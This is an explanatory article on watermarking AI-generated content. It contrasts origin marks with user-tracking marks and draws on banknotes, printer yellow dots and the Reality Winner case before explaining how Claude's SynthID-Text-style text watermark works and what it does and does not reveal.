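# Authenticity Watermarks and Tracking Watermarks in AI-Generated Content

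## What visible and hidden marks can record

A watermark is a mark that a maker builds into an object to record information about it. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for AI output, trace the practice to thirteenth-century paper mills, which fixed wire patterns to their moulds so that every sheet carried the mill's mark. By the eighteenth century, currency makers relied on watermarks to deter forgers. Companies that run AI generators have adopted the technique for images, video, sound and text. Some of their marks are visible logos, and others are slight changes to pixels, sound or word choice that only software can detect. A mark may show only that AI made the item, or it may carry a number that can be traced to a single request or person.

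### One image, four marks

Suppose someone with an account at an online image generator asks for a picture of a harbour at night. The company that runs the generator (the provider) could add a visible logo, a hidden signal that means "made by AI", a hidden number for that request, and a hidden number for the account. People can learn different things from the picture depending on the mark and on who is checking it.

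| Mark | A stranger learns | The provider learns | A court learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible logo | That the picture apparently came from this provider's AI | Little more | Little more, since anyone can paste a logo on or crop it off |
| Hidden "made by AI" signal | Nothing by eye; a yes or no if the provider offers a public checker | That its AI made or edited the picture | The provider's evidence that its AI was involved |
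| Hidden request number | At most, a number with no obvious meaning | The time, prompt and account, if it kept them | Whatever the provider's records still hold |
| Hidden account number | At most, that two pictures share a source | The account, and other pictures from it | The account holder's details, though someone else may have typed the prompt |

To trace a request number, the provider needs a lookup record, a stored table that connects an identifier to a request, account, device or person. If the provider deletes the table, it can no longer trace the number. Matching an account number to a name also requires a customer list. But unlike a request number, an account number lets anyone who can read it tell that two pictures came from the same account, even without knowing whose account it is.

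*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes a scammer who uses a chatbot to court victims online and persuade them to send money. After a victim discovers the scam, the chatbot's messages may reach the police, the messaging platform and the AI provider. If the messages carry only a mark showing that they are AI-generated, none of these parties can use it to identify the account that produced them. A mark tied to the account would let the provider cut off the scammer's access and would give the police a lead.

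Such a mark is still weaker evidence than it may look. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking*, point out that finding a mark and matching it to a user are both statistical decisions, and that neither proves ownership on its own. If a mark survives edits, someone can also alter a harmless generated picture into a damaging one that still carries the mark. Zhao and colleagues raise this as a problem for blaming the provider, but it applies equally to blaming the user.

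### Four questions a mark may answer

- Is this genuine? An authenticity mark is meant to show that an object or file is genuine, or to deter counterfeiting.
- Did AI make it? An origin mark shows only that AI, or a particular provider's AI, made or processed the content.
- Which generation event produced it? A generation identifier is a number unique to one act of generation, such as the number that Microsoft's Paint and Photos put in each AI image.
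- Who requested it? A user-identifying mark belongs to one account, person or device. The dots that colour printers add to a page are a mark of this kind for a device.

A hidden mark that carries a generation identifier, or that is itself assigned to one user, is a tracking watermark. The digital rights group Access Now, in *Watermarking & generative AI*, considers marks that identify the AI model "somewhat less dangerous" than marks that identify the person using it, because the latter could help authorities find dissidents or expose whistleblowers. It also sees some risk in origin marks, since a dyslexic writer who uses a chatbot to tidy up a text could face discrimination if a label credits the text to AI.

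Access Now and Zhao and colleagues both mention banknotes when they introduce the subject. A banknote's watermark shows that the note is genuine, while an AI origin mark shows that a picture is artificial. A shopkeeper has good reason to refuse a note without a watermark, but a picture without an AI mark may be a photograph or may come from a generator that adds no marks. Access Now therefore advises people to treat a missing mark as a reason to look harder at the source. Someone passing off an AI picture as a photograph wants to remove the mark, rather than add one as a counterfeiter does.

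The two purposes can also require opposite designs. *Software Watermarking*, a set of lecture slides (Collberg, 2011), describes "validation marks" that must be fragile. If someone edits a crime scene photograph to move a gun from one person's hand to another's, the mark should break, revealing the change. A mark that identifies content as AI-generated, however, is of little use unless it survives cropping, compression and reposting.

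### How a hidden mark works

Embedding a mark means changing the content slightly, in a pattern that depends on a secret value called the key. A detector is a tool that tests for the pattern. Collberg sets out a simple method for images called Patchwork:

1. The program uses the key to start a random number generator, which picks two pixels.
2. It makes the first pixel a little brighter, by 5 units, and the second darker by the same amount.
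3. It repeats this about 10,000 times with new pairs.
4. Later, the detector uses the same key to find the same pairs, and adds up the differences in brightness.

In an unmarked picture, the differences between paired pixels mostly cancel out. The mark adds 10 units to each pair's difference, which brings the total to roughly 100,000. Someone without the key does not know which pixels to compare.

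Newer systems replace the fixed procedure with trained neural networks. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses for its AI images. An encoder adds the mark to the finished picture and a decoder checks for it. Google trained both on altered pictures so that the mark would survive everyday handling. Other methods put the mark in the random noise that an image generator starts from.

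A detector does not have to reveal everything a mark contains. Zhao and colleagues allow for separate keys to add a mark, detect it and read its message. A provider can therefore offer the public a yes-or-no check while keeping the message private.

### Presence-only marks and marks that carry a message

Patchwork as described above is a presence-only, or "zero-bit", mark, which means the detector can report only that the mark is there. A "multi-bit" mark also carries a payload, a message measured in bits. *UniMark* (2026) describes one such method for image generators that build a picture from a sequence of small units called tokens. The method splits the sequence into blocks and makes the generator favour one set of tokens within a block to write a 1, or the opposite set to write a 0.

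The bits can stand for anything. *UniMark* suggests user identifiers, timestamps and model version numbers, and *ADD for Multi-Bit Image Watermarking* (2026) adds owner identifiers and IP addresses. An IP address could lead investigators to an internet connection even if the AI provider has no lookup record.

Each extra bit doubles how many different numbers a payload can hold. Ten bits give 1,024 numbers and twenty give about a million. Thirty bits are enough to number about a billion users, and thirty-three would cover everyone alive. Image watermarks can already hold far more. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits, and the rival systems that Gowal and colleagues tested hold between 32 and 256. Meta's Pixel Seal holds 256 bits, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026). By contrast, Zhao and colleagues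 found that practical text watermarks typically carry no more than a few bits.

According to the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), longer messages lower image quality, cause more misread bits and make the mark less resistant to distortion. Reading a message is also harder than detecting one. In the experiment with Pixel Seal, a mark counted as present if more than three quarters of its 256 bits were read correctly, so it could pass with as many as 63 bits wrong. In a bare account number, one wrong bit points to a different account. If a decoder reads each bit correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads a whole 30-bit number correctly about 74% of the time and a 136-bit message about 25% of the time. Designers therefore use part of the payload for error correction, which lets the decoder repair some of its mistakes.

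### A separate key for every user

A presence-only mark can still identify people. With Patchwork, a provider could give every account its own key, so that each user's pictures had a different set of brightened pixels. To trace a picture, the provider would run the detector with each key and see which matched. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) describes converting a presence-only mark in this way as "rather easy". To the public, the picture would look the same as one marked with a single company-wide key.

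*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), which introduced a well-known presence-only mark for images, ended with the question of whether every user of a generator could have a unique key. For Tree-Ring, the answer was close to no. Lee and Cho report that, on a set of distorted images, the detector found Tree-Ring's mark 70% of the time but picked the right key out of 2,048 only 12.5% of the time. HSQR, a later method of the same family, picked the right key out of 8,192 in 99.5% of cases. Picking one key out of 8,192 conveys as much information as a 13-bit payload, although Lee and Cho's comparison lists HSQR's payload as zero. That many keys would be enough to single out one employee in a large company, but far too few for a billion users.

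The difficulty grows with the number of keys, because each one is another chance of a false match. If an unmarked item has probability *p* of matching any one key by accident, Fernandez and colleagues give the probability that it matches at least one of *M* keys as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. If *p* is one in a million and there are a million users, this probability is 63%. To keep false alarms rare, the provider has to require a closer match, and so misses more of the marked items. Fernandez and colleagues simulated this with marked text, holding the overall rate of false alarms at one in a million. With one of the two methods they tried, they identified the right user 69% of the time among 10 users and 55% among 10,000. They separately counted "false accusations", where the text is marked but the test picks the wrong user, and found none at that setting when nobody had tampered with the text.

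Checking every key also takes time. Cohen and colleagues judge it too slow for a service like ChatGPT, which reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users when they wrote. They instead use two keys for each binary digit of an account number, one for 0 and the other for 1. A 30-bit number then needs 60 keys instead of about a billion, and the provider marks each user's text with the 30 keys that match the digits of that user's number. The watermark serves as an origin mark in a short passage, where it shows only that AI wrote the text, and becomes a user-identifying mark when the passage is long enough to identify the account.

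### Visibility and purpose are independent

Visible and hidden marks can each be used to label content or to trace people, and products in ordinary use include examples of every combination.

| | Shows that AI made it | Identifies a person |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Gemini's logo on an AI image | The viewer's email address across a Google Meet screen |
| Hidden | SynthID in an AI image | Zoom's "audio signature" in a recording |

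The logo on content from Gemini, Google's AI app, became optional on August 14, 2026, except in countries where the law requires it. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026) explains that the hidden SynthID mark stays either way. Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that anyone could upload an image and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* states that a positive result means Google's AI created or edited all or part of the item. This result indicates the item's origin but not what else the mark may hold. Gowal and colleagues describe payloads as necessary for telling customers apart when several companies use the same watermarking service.

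In Meet, Google's video-call service, the host can overlay each viewer's email address and the meeting code on the video. Google lists tracing unauthorised copies as one use. Zoom offers a similar visible mark and an inaudible one, which embeds personal information about whoever records the meeting in the audio. Davidson College's *Adding Watermarks to Your Zoom Meetings* tells staff that Zoom can help work out who made a leaked recording. Participants can be told about the inaudible mark even though they cannot hear it. The Intercept (2021) reported that Zoom shows a green icon while the feature is on.

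### The older meaning of "fingerprint"

In technical work on copying, a "fingerprint" is a mark that differs in every copy. Collberg contrasts it with an authorship mark, which identifies the copyright owner. Collberg's example of fingerprinting involves Academy Award screening tapes that an actor gave away. Cohen and colleagues describe how a film distributor might fingerprint a film by giving each reviewer's copy a different code and hiding one letter of it in each of several scenes. Reviewers who work together can splice scenes from their copies to make the source harder to trace. "Fingerprinting codes" are designed to let the distributor still identify at least one of them if the group is not too large.

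AI researchers use the word "fingerprint" more loosely. The full title of *Tree-Ring Watermarks* calls its marks "fingerprints", although the basic method only shows that a mark is present. Gowal and colleagues use "fingerprinting" to mean computing a compact description of each generated image and storing it in a database, so that the company can later search for a match. This kind of content fingerprint adds nothing to the file, so there is no mark to find or remove. But the company has to keep a record of what its users made, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a record of everything a model produces could expose private exchanges with it.

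## Banknotes and colour printers

Anyone can check a banknote's watermark, and many copiers will not copy a note because they detect a pattern printed on it. Neither the watermark nor the pattern identifies who holds the note. Many colour laser printers also add a hidden mark to help fight counterfeiting, but this mark records which machine printed the page and often when.

### Checking a note by eye

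To check a euro note, a shopkeeper can hold it up to the light. The Bundesbank's *Quick test*, a guide from Germany's central bank, explains that a shadowy picture of the mythological figure Europa, the note's value and its main motif then appears. If the shopkeeper lays the note on a dark surface, the picture's light areas turn dark, because the paper is thinner there and lets the background show through. A colour copier records only the light that bounces off a page, so it misses most of the picture.

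People can check a banknote's watermark without equipment or records. In *Recognition of banknotes*, the Bank of Finland estimates that checking a note takes a few seconds for people who know the notes, and advises them to check several features rather than one. All genuine notes of the same design have the same watermark, so the watermark cannot be used to identify an individual note or the person who spent it.

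A serial number does identify a single note. According to the U.S. Currency Education Program's *Banknote Identifiers and Symbols*, every American note has its own serial number, and a $100 bill shows it twice on the front, as a combination of eleven letters and digits. The number doesn't identify a person, though. Police can use serial numbers to trace ransom money only if somebody wrote them down before handing it over. That list would be a lookup record, which shops don't make when they give change.

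### How copiers and software recognise money

Since about 1996, many central banks have also printed a pattern of small circles that copiers can recognise. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed it in 2002 and named it the EURion constellation, after the euro and Orion. The pattern has five circles, each a millimetre across and usually yellow, green or orange. Designers often work them into the artwork. On an older British £20 note they are the heads of musical notes, and on the American $20 they are the zeros in small, scattered yellow 20s.

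On a slide that Murdoch reproduced in *Software Detection of Currency* (2004), Kuhn explained how copiers find the pattern. The circles stand out in the blue channel of the scanned image because yellow ink absorbs blue light. The copier compares each part of the image with a template of a circle, then tests whether five matches are in the right arrangement. If they are, it blocks the copy.

Image-editing programs also block banknotes, but Murdoch found that they use a different method. Adobe Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro opened a picture of part of a £10 note that contained every known EURion pattern on the note. When Murdoch added a single column of pixels at the edge, the programs identified the picture as money, even with the circles blanked out. The watermarking company Digimarc had written the detection code for the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG). The code detects some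 feature that is spread widely across the note. One square piece of an English £20 note, covering only about 1.5% of the scan, was enough to trigger it.

CBCDG now has 36 members, all central banks or note printing authorities. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* states that manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily, that it does not track anyone's use of a computer, and that independent testers confirmed it does not affect privacy. Outsiders have had to accept some of these claims without checking them; Adobe told reporters that even it could not see the source code. But the program only has to decide whether a picture shows money, which it can do without tracking or identifying the user.

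### The yellow dots

Colour laser printers and copiers can produce convincing forgeries of many things besides banknotes. To help investigators trace a forged page to the machine that made it, many manufacturers have their machines print a grid of tiny yellow dots across every colour page. The dots are almost invisible on white paper in ordinary light but look black under blue light.

In 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worked out the tracking-dot code for the Xerox DocuColor line of printers. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, measuring about half an inch by one inch. The printer repeats the grid over the whole page, so a torn-off piece may still hold a complete copy.

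A dot stands for 1 and a gap for 0. The top row and the left-hand column are for checking errors. The other seven rows are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, from top to bottom, and the values of the dots in a column add up to a number. Each column for the serial number holds two decimal digits, and other columns hold the parts of the date and time.

### Decoding a page from a San Francisco print shop

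While it was still trying to break the code, EFF published the pattern from a test page that it had printed on a DocuColor 12 at a FedEx Kinko's shop in San Francisco. It wrote each of the 15 columns as a hexadecimal number, a compact notation for binary. Column 5, for example, was 8C, which is 10001100 in binary, with a 1 for each dot from top to bottom. At that point EFF could not tell what the numbers meant. EFF's *docucolor.cgi* (2005), a program that it released that October along with the guide, shows which column holds what. With the top row left out, the pattern reads as follows:

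| Column | Hexadecimal | Values of the dots | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 32 + 16 + 2 | 50 | Minute |
| 5 | 8C | 8 + 4 | 12 | Hour |
| 6 | 15 | 16 + 4 + 1 | 21 | Day |
| 7 | 86 | 4 + 2 | 6 | Month |
| 8 | 85 | 4 + 1 | 5 | Year, 2005 |
| 14 | 15 | 16 + 4 + 1 | 21 | Serial number, digits 1 and 2 |
| 13 | 85 | 4 + 1 | 05 | Digits 3 and 4 |
| 12 | 1C | 16 + 8 + 4 | 28 | Digits 5 and 6 |
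| 11 | B9 | 32 + 16 + 8 + 1 | 57 | Digits 7 and 8 |

Printer number 21052857 therefore printed the page at 12:50 on 21 June 2005, if its clock was right. Some models use only six digits, in which case the serial number is 052857.

The check dots make a misreading easy to catch. Every column should contain an odd number of dots, and so should every row except the top one. Suppose a reader misses the dot for 16 in column 6 and reads the day as 5 instead of 21. Column 6 then appears to have two dots and the row of 16s appears to have six. Both counts are even, so the missing dot must be where that column and row cross.

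EFF's team decoded the dots by comparing pages that supporters had sent in from many printers and by printing the same page repeatedly on one machine. Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* reports that the right-hand part of the grid stayed the same from page to page, while other parts changed step by step. The fixed part held the serial number and the changing part held the time. Seth Schoen of EFF said that, given two pages, he could tell whether they came from the same printer and which was printed first. This linkability does not require knowing who owns the printer.

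Linking a serial number to a printer's owner requires a record of who bought the machine. EFF describes how a distributor may keep a database of buyers. For the test page, that record would probably lead to FedEx Kinko's rather than to the customer who used the printer. In a home with one printer and one adult, it would come much closer to identifying the author. The date and time narrow the search further, since few people print on the same machine in the same minute.

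Unlike a watermark such as Patchwork, the DocuColor code has no key. It was protected only by the secrecy of its layout, and once EFF published that, anyone with a magnifying glass could read the dots. The check dots guard against mistakes rather than forgery, so someone with a printer that adds no dots of its own could, in principle, print another machine's number on a page and cast suspicion on that machine's owner.

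### Why manufacturers added them

Xerox and the US Secret Service, which investigates fake currency, have both said that the dots are there because of counterfeiting. Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, told Tuohey (2004), in *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents*, that Xerox had developed the technique about 20 years earlier. Several countries had been uneasy about letting Xerox sell colour copiers because people could use them to forge banknotes.

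Weinstein (1999), in *IDs in Color Copies*, gives a similar account, based on a conversation with one of Xerox's anti-counterfeiting experts. Colour copiers first appeared in Japan, and manufacturers there began adding identifiers, hoping to head off laws that would restrict the machines. One American manufacturer's early version was a serial number etched on the underside of the copier's glass. The companies therefore also had a commercial motive, because they wanted governments to let them sell the copiers.

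According to the newspaper column *Privacy worries?*, a Secret Service spokesman said in 2005 that copiers and printers produced 56% of counterfeit currency, up from 1% ten years earlier. It is harder to tell how much the dots helped. Weinstein reports that the Secret Service had seen attempts at counterfeiting on colour copiers fall by roughly 30% as word of the manufacturers' countermeasures spread. But those countermeasures also included copiers that spoiled a suspected banknote with extra cyan toner, so the fall cannot be attributed to the dots alone.

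Accounts differ on how large a part governments played. Crean said that Xerox developed the first system in house, with the US government "on board all along". EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reported that the Secret Service had admitted to a deal with selected manufacturers. EFF later obtained government documents that, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Printer yellow dot tracking*, "suggested" that all the major manufacturers had a secret agreement with governments.

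### How the public found out

Information about the printer identifiers was available before 2004, the year to which many histories date public awareness. Weinstein's report appeared in an internet privacy digest in December 1999. It described the identifiers as common knowledge in the copier industry, though people outside the industry often dismissed them as an urban legend. Route Fifty (2000) relayed the story the following March.

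Printer markings drew wider attention in October 2004, when the magazine PC World reported that Dutch railway police were using them to investigate a large ticket-forging operation. In Tuohey's article the following month, Crean compared the mark to a license plate and explained how to see the dots with a blue light. Canon, which the Dutch coverage had named as another company with the technology, declined to comment.

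EFF then asked the public for test pages and began a list of printers that produced visible dots. It stopped updating the list in 2017. Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* quotes EFF's explanation that all recent colour laser printers probably leave some kind of tracking code, "not necessarily using yellow dots". A page with no visible dots may therefore still be traceable.

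In 2018, TU Dresden, a German university, announced that its researchers had examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found dot patterns that nobody had described before. They released software that decodes the dots and can also print extra ones to make the pattern unreadable.

Manufacturers disclosed much less. Xerox told buyers in a brochure for the DocuColor 6060 that each copy carried a label, invisible under normal conditions, which could identify the machine. Most companies did not mention the marks in their support materials. In a 2014 paper, Maya Embar and colleagues found that no manufacturer had fully explained how its marks worked or what they contained (abstract in Schneier, *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, 2014).

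### No law required the dots, and none limited their use

Embar and colleagues also found no law that required companies to track printer users, and none that stopped them from dropping the practice or letting customers opt out. Fifteen years earlier, Weinstein had likewise found no legal requirement in the United States, but manufacturers had the "clear impression" that Congress would soon pass one if they left the identifiers out.

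No law restricted what the authorities could do with the dots, either. EFF's *Is Your Printer Spying On You?* (2005) pointed out that only a manufacturer's own privacy policy, if it had one, protected the author of an anonymous leaflet from being identified by a government agency. The Secret Service said it used the dots only in criminal cases. Crean assured EFF that Xerox identified machines only for suspected counterfeit currency, and never for pamphlets or letters. John Morris, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Tuohey that such assurances meant little without a law to enforce them.

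Xerox required a court order before it would decode a page, but by 1999 some government agencies no longer needed one, according to the expert who spoke to Weinstein. The expert also said that Xerox had dropped plans to record the date and time because owners so often set the clocks wrong. But the test page from San Francisco shows that at least one Xerox model was printing both by 2005.

### The Reality Winner case

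In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), mailed a classified report to the news site The Intercept. Winner later pleaded guilty and received a prison sentence of more than five years. Popular accounts often say the yellow dots led to the arrest. In August 2026, for example, The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, wrote that forensic analysis of the dots had led to Winner and that the guilty plea was based on that evidence.

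The FBI's sworn account is different. Justin Garrick, the agent who applied for the arrest warrant, set out the evidence in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (2017):

1. On 30 May, the news site contacted the agency about a forthcoming story and gave it a copy of the report.
2. The agency noticed that the pages seemed to have been folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand.
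3. It checked who had opened the report and found that six people, including Winner, had printed it.
4. It searched the six people's desk computers. Only Winner had been in e-mail contact with the news site.
5. On 3 June, Garrick spoke to Winner at home in Augusta, Georgia. Winner admitted printing the report, taking it out of the office and posting it to the news site.

Garrick's affidavit does not mention dots. The e-mails that set Winner apart were unrelated to the leak. According to Heavy's (2017) summary of the court papers, Winner wrote from a personal account on 30 and 31 March to ask for a podcast transcript and to confirm a subscription. The leaked report is dated 5 May, so it did not exist at the time.

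The Intercept published the pages with the dots still on them, and a reader who knew the code could have recovered the printer's serial number and the time of printing. These details alone would have identified an office printer that several people may have shared. Matching them against the agency's printing records might have reduced six suspects to one. But the agency already had the six names, and searching their computers was quick.

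Investigators may also have looked at the dots. Garrick wrote that the affidavit was meant only to establish probable cause and left out some of what he knew. Stand With Reality's *Original Court Documents*, a list of filings compiled by Winner's supporters, includes many that are classified or restricted. It also shows that the defence asked the court to exclude Winner's statements to the FBI, which suggests how important the confession was. The public record explains the arrest through printing records, an e-mail search and a confession, and any role for the dots is conjecture.

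### From banknotes to railway tickets and trading cards

Less famous cases provide better evidence of the dots serving other purposes. The Dutch police used them to trace forged railway tickets rather than banknotes. In early 2025, collectors used them to examine supposed prototypes of Pokémon trading cards from the mid-1990s, which a grading company had certified as authentic. The dots on many of the cards gave a printing date in 2024. The collectors needed only the date, so they could use a mark designed for tracing forgers to test whether the cards were genuine, without Xerox, the police or a customer database.

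Both examples still concern forgery. EFF's greatest fear was that the dots would be used to trace dissidents through their leaflets. The Winner case comes closest to this, but the dots' role in it is unproven. The case does show that a mark introduced against counterfeiters also appears on the pages a whistleblower prints, where anyone who can read it may use it. A single disputed case cannot show how often that happens. Xerox told Weinstein in 1999 that it received a couple of decoding requests a week from within the United States, but did not break them down by purpose.

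## Claude's text watermark: identifying the model

Text written by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, carries a hidden mark. According to Anthropic, the mark has no equivalent of the serial number that a colour printer can add to every page. It shows only that Claude was probably involved, which makes it an origin mark.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) traces the news to a help-centre article that Anthropic published on 10 August 2026. Four days later, the company answered questions about the method and privacy in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic was adding the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. The technique is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024. Google had been using SynthID-Text in Gemini since that year (Bergmann, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's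 what you need to know*, 2026).

### How a key influences the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number determines which one it uses. In Anthropic's example, either "overcast" or "grey" could follow "The weather today was cold and…", and most readers would not care which. A text watermark uses such choices by replacing the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few words. The choices look just as random to a reader, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation.

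Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In Aaronson's method, the program calculates a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each possible next word and picks the word with the highest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives that word. An unlikely word needs an *r* very close to 1 to be picked, but a likely word can be picked with a middling *r*, so each word is still picked with probability *p*. The detector later checks whether the words in a text have unusually high values of *r*.

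Marking machine-written text dates back to at least 2011. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) mentions a method from that year that Google presumably used to recognise its own automatic translations and keep them out of future training data.

One drawback of Aaronson's method is that the same prompt and key always produce the same choice. According to *MirrorMark* (2026), SynthID-Text allows more varied answers because it keeps part of the choice random. It does this by holding a tournament for each word, which *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) sets out as follows:

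1. The program combines the key with the preceding words to produce a seed, a starting value for its calculations.
2. It uses the seed to give every possible next word a score.
3. It draws several candidates at random, using the model's own probabilities. The same word can come up more than once.
4. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher score goes through.
5. The winners meet in further rounds, each with a new set of scores, until one word is left. That word goes into the text.

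A three-round tournament needs eight candidates. They are all sampled using the model's probabilities, so a word that Claude would hardly ever use has almost no chance of entering. Anthropic's example is "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast".

To test a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate each word's score, then checks whether high scores are more common than they would be by chance. It does not need to run the language model again.

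### A worked example

Suppose the model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey". In this simplified example, the tournament has one round with two candidates, each word scores 0 or 1 at random, and a coin toss settles ties.

- Half the time, both candidates are the same word. There is no real contest, and the word has a 50% chance of scoring 1.
- Half the time, the candidates are different words. The winner scores 1 unless both words score 0, so the chance is 75%.

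The average of the two is 62.5%. In text that a person or a different AI wrote, the words have no connection to the key, so only about 50% of them score 1.

A single word therefore can't show whether text is marked, but the difference adds up over many words. Over 200 such choices, unmarked text would average 100 ones and marked text 125. The count in unmarked text varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. A count of 125 is about 3.5 standard deviations above 100, and roughly one in 4,000 unmarked texts would reach it.

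*TextSeal* (2026), which compares SynthID-Text with a newer watermark, gives the general formula:

*z* = (*S* − *N*μ₀) / (σ₀√*N*)

Here *S* is the total score (125 in the example), *N* is the number of scores (200), and μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of one score in unmarked text (both ½). The watermark is easier to detect in longer text because the expected surplus of ones grows in proportion to *N*, while chance variation grows only with its square root.

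| Choices | Ones expected in unmarked text | Ones expected in marked text | Standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 31 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 100 | 125 | 3.5 |
| 800 | 400 | 500 | 7.1 |

Real tournaments have more rounds, so each word supplies several scores and a shorter text can give the same confidence.

The key gives "grey" the higher score after some words and "overcast" the higher score after others, so over many sentences each still appears half the time. To test whether readers noticed any difference, Google used the watermark on part of Gemini's traffic and compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It found no statistically significant difference.

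### What supports Anthropic's privacy statement

Anthropic says the watermark "carries no identifying information and can't be traced to a specific person", organisation or chat. It adds that no one could use the mark or its key to recover information about the user.

The published method is consistent with this statement. Both *MirrorMark* and *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) classify SynthID-Text as a zero-bit watermark, meaning it carries no payload. The scores depend on the key and the preceding words, not on the user's account. The detector measures how well the text fits the key, and the result contains no customer identifier. InfoQ (2026) likewise describes the watermark as operating only when the model picks its words, without encoding customer identity, prompts or conversation data.

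All of this supports the statement only if Anthropic uses the same key for everyone's text. Anthropic refers to "our key" in the singular, which suggests that it does. With a shared key, the watermarks in two texts from one account are no more alike than those in texts from different accounts, so they can't be used to link the two texts either.

People outside Anthropic cannot confirm this by reading Claude's output, because a separate key for every account would leave no visible trace. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* warns that only the provider holding the key can run the test, and that nobody else can confirm the result. Anthropic also describes its system as "a version of" SynthID-Text but does not give the settings or say how it stores its keys.

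Outsiders can learn a little by experiment. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a statistical test for whether a model has a watermark, using only the model's answers to many prompts. The test detected SynthID-Text when the researchers added that watermark to Gemma-7B, an open Google model. It did not detect the watermark in Gemini 1.5 Flash accessed through Google's developer interface, which was consistent with Google's statement that the company was watermarking only text from the Gemini website and app.

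Someone could in principle use a similar approach to check whether accounts have separate keys, by sending the same prompts many times from two accounts and comparing how often each word follows the same preceding words. These word preferences should match if the accounts share a key and differ if each has its own.

Neither result would be conclusive. Providers can have other reasons to use several keys. For example, the watermark that the French company Mistral announced in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December 2026 uses multiple hidden sets of keys to keep answers varied. And if two test accounts matched, a third might still have its own key. To check properly, an auditor would need to see Anthropic's software and how it assigns keys.

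Anthropic's statement also covers only the watermark, and a provider that stores conversations could still search them for a matching passage.

### What would have to change to identify users

A provider could turn the same method into a tracking watermark by giving each account its own key, or by keeping one key and adding a payload. *WorldCup Sampling* and *MirrorMark* are both designed to add a payload.

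The worked example suggests a simple way to write a digit into text. To write a 1, the program picks the option with the higher score, as before. To write a 0, it picks the option with the lower score. Over 200 choices, the detector should then find about 125 ones if the digit is 1 and about 75 if it is 0. The provider could divide a text into parts and write one digit in each, as *UniMark* does with images, to spell out an account number.

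At this rate, a 30-bit account number would need 6,000 such choices, far more than an ordinary e-mail contains. A tournament with more rounds would need fewer. The need for this much text gives some protection to people who write short passages, but little to someone who publishes a long report or whose messages investigators can collect and analyse together.

Neither change would require training a new model, because the watermark operates after the model calculates its probabilities. Anthropic's choice of keys and payload is therefore what currently prevents the mark from identifying users.

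### Which Claude text has the mark

By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. They include every current model, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and several that Anthropic released before the EU rules applied. In six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how much the model's word choices vary.

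The mark applies worldwide, including in countries with no such law. Anthropic said in August that it did not yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. The mark covers Claude's apps, the coding tool Claude Code, and the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. It also covers supported models that customers reach through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users see no label and cannot turn the mark off.

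Most people who receive a text cannot check it for the mark. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, and organisations have to request access. Those eligible include:

- regulators and law enforcement;
- media organisations and fact-checkers;
- independent researchers and educational organisations;
- civil society groups in the EU;
- selected companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act.

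Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Limited access affects writers as well as readers, because a student whose university has the detector may be unable to run the same test before handing in an essay or to challenge the university's result afterwards.

That student's case also shows that an origin mark can affect a person it does not identify. The university already knows whose essay it is, so even a result indicating only that Claude was probably involved tells the university something about the student. The same result for an anonymous leaflet would not reveal the author.

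### Short, factual, edited and translated text

Short passages contain too few word choices for the detector to count. The watermark can also be hard to detect in long factual passages, because the model has less choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so both candidates in the tournament would be the same word and the key would have no influence. The same is true of much computer code, although Anthropic notes that comments in it leave more room for a mark.

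In the worked example, the signal weakens quickly as one word becomes much more likely than the other. If one word has a 95% probability and the other 5%, the two candidates differ less than a tenth of the time, so the expected share of ones falls from 62.5% to 52.4%. The detector would then need about 5,500 choices, instead of 200, to reach the same 3.5 standard deviations.

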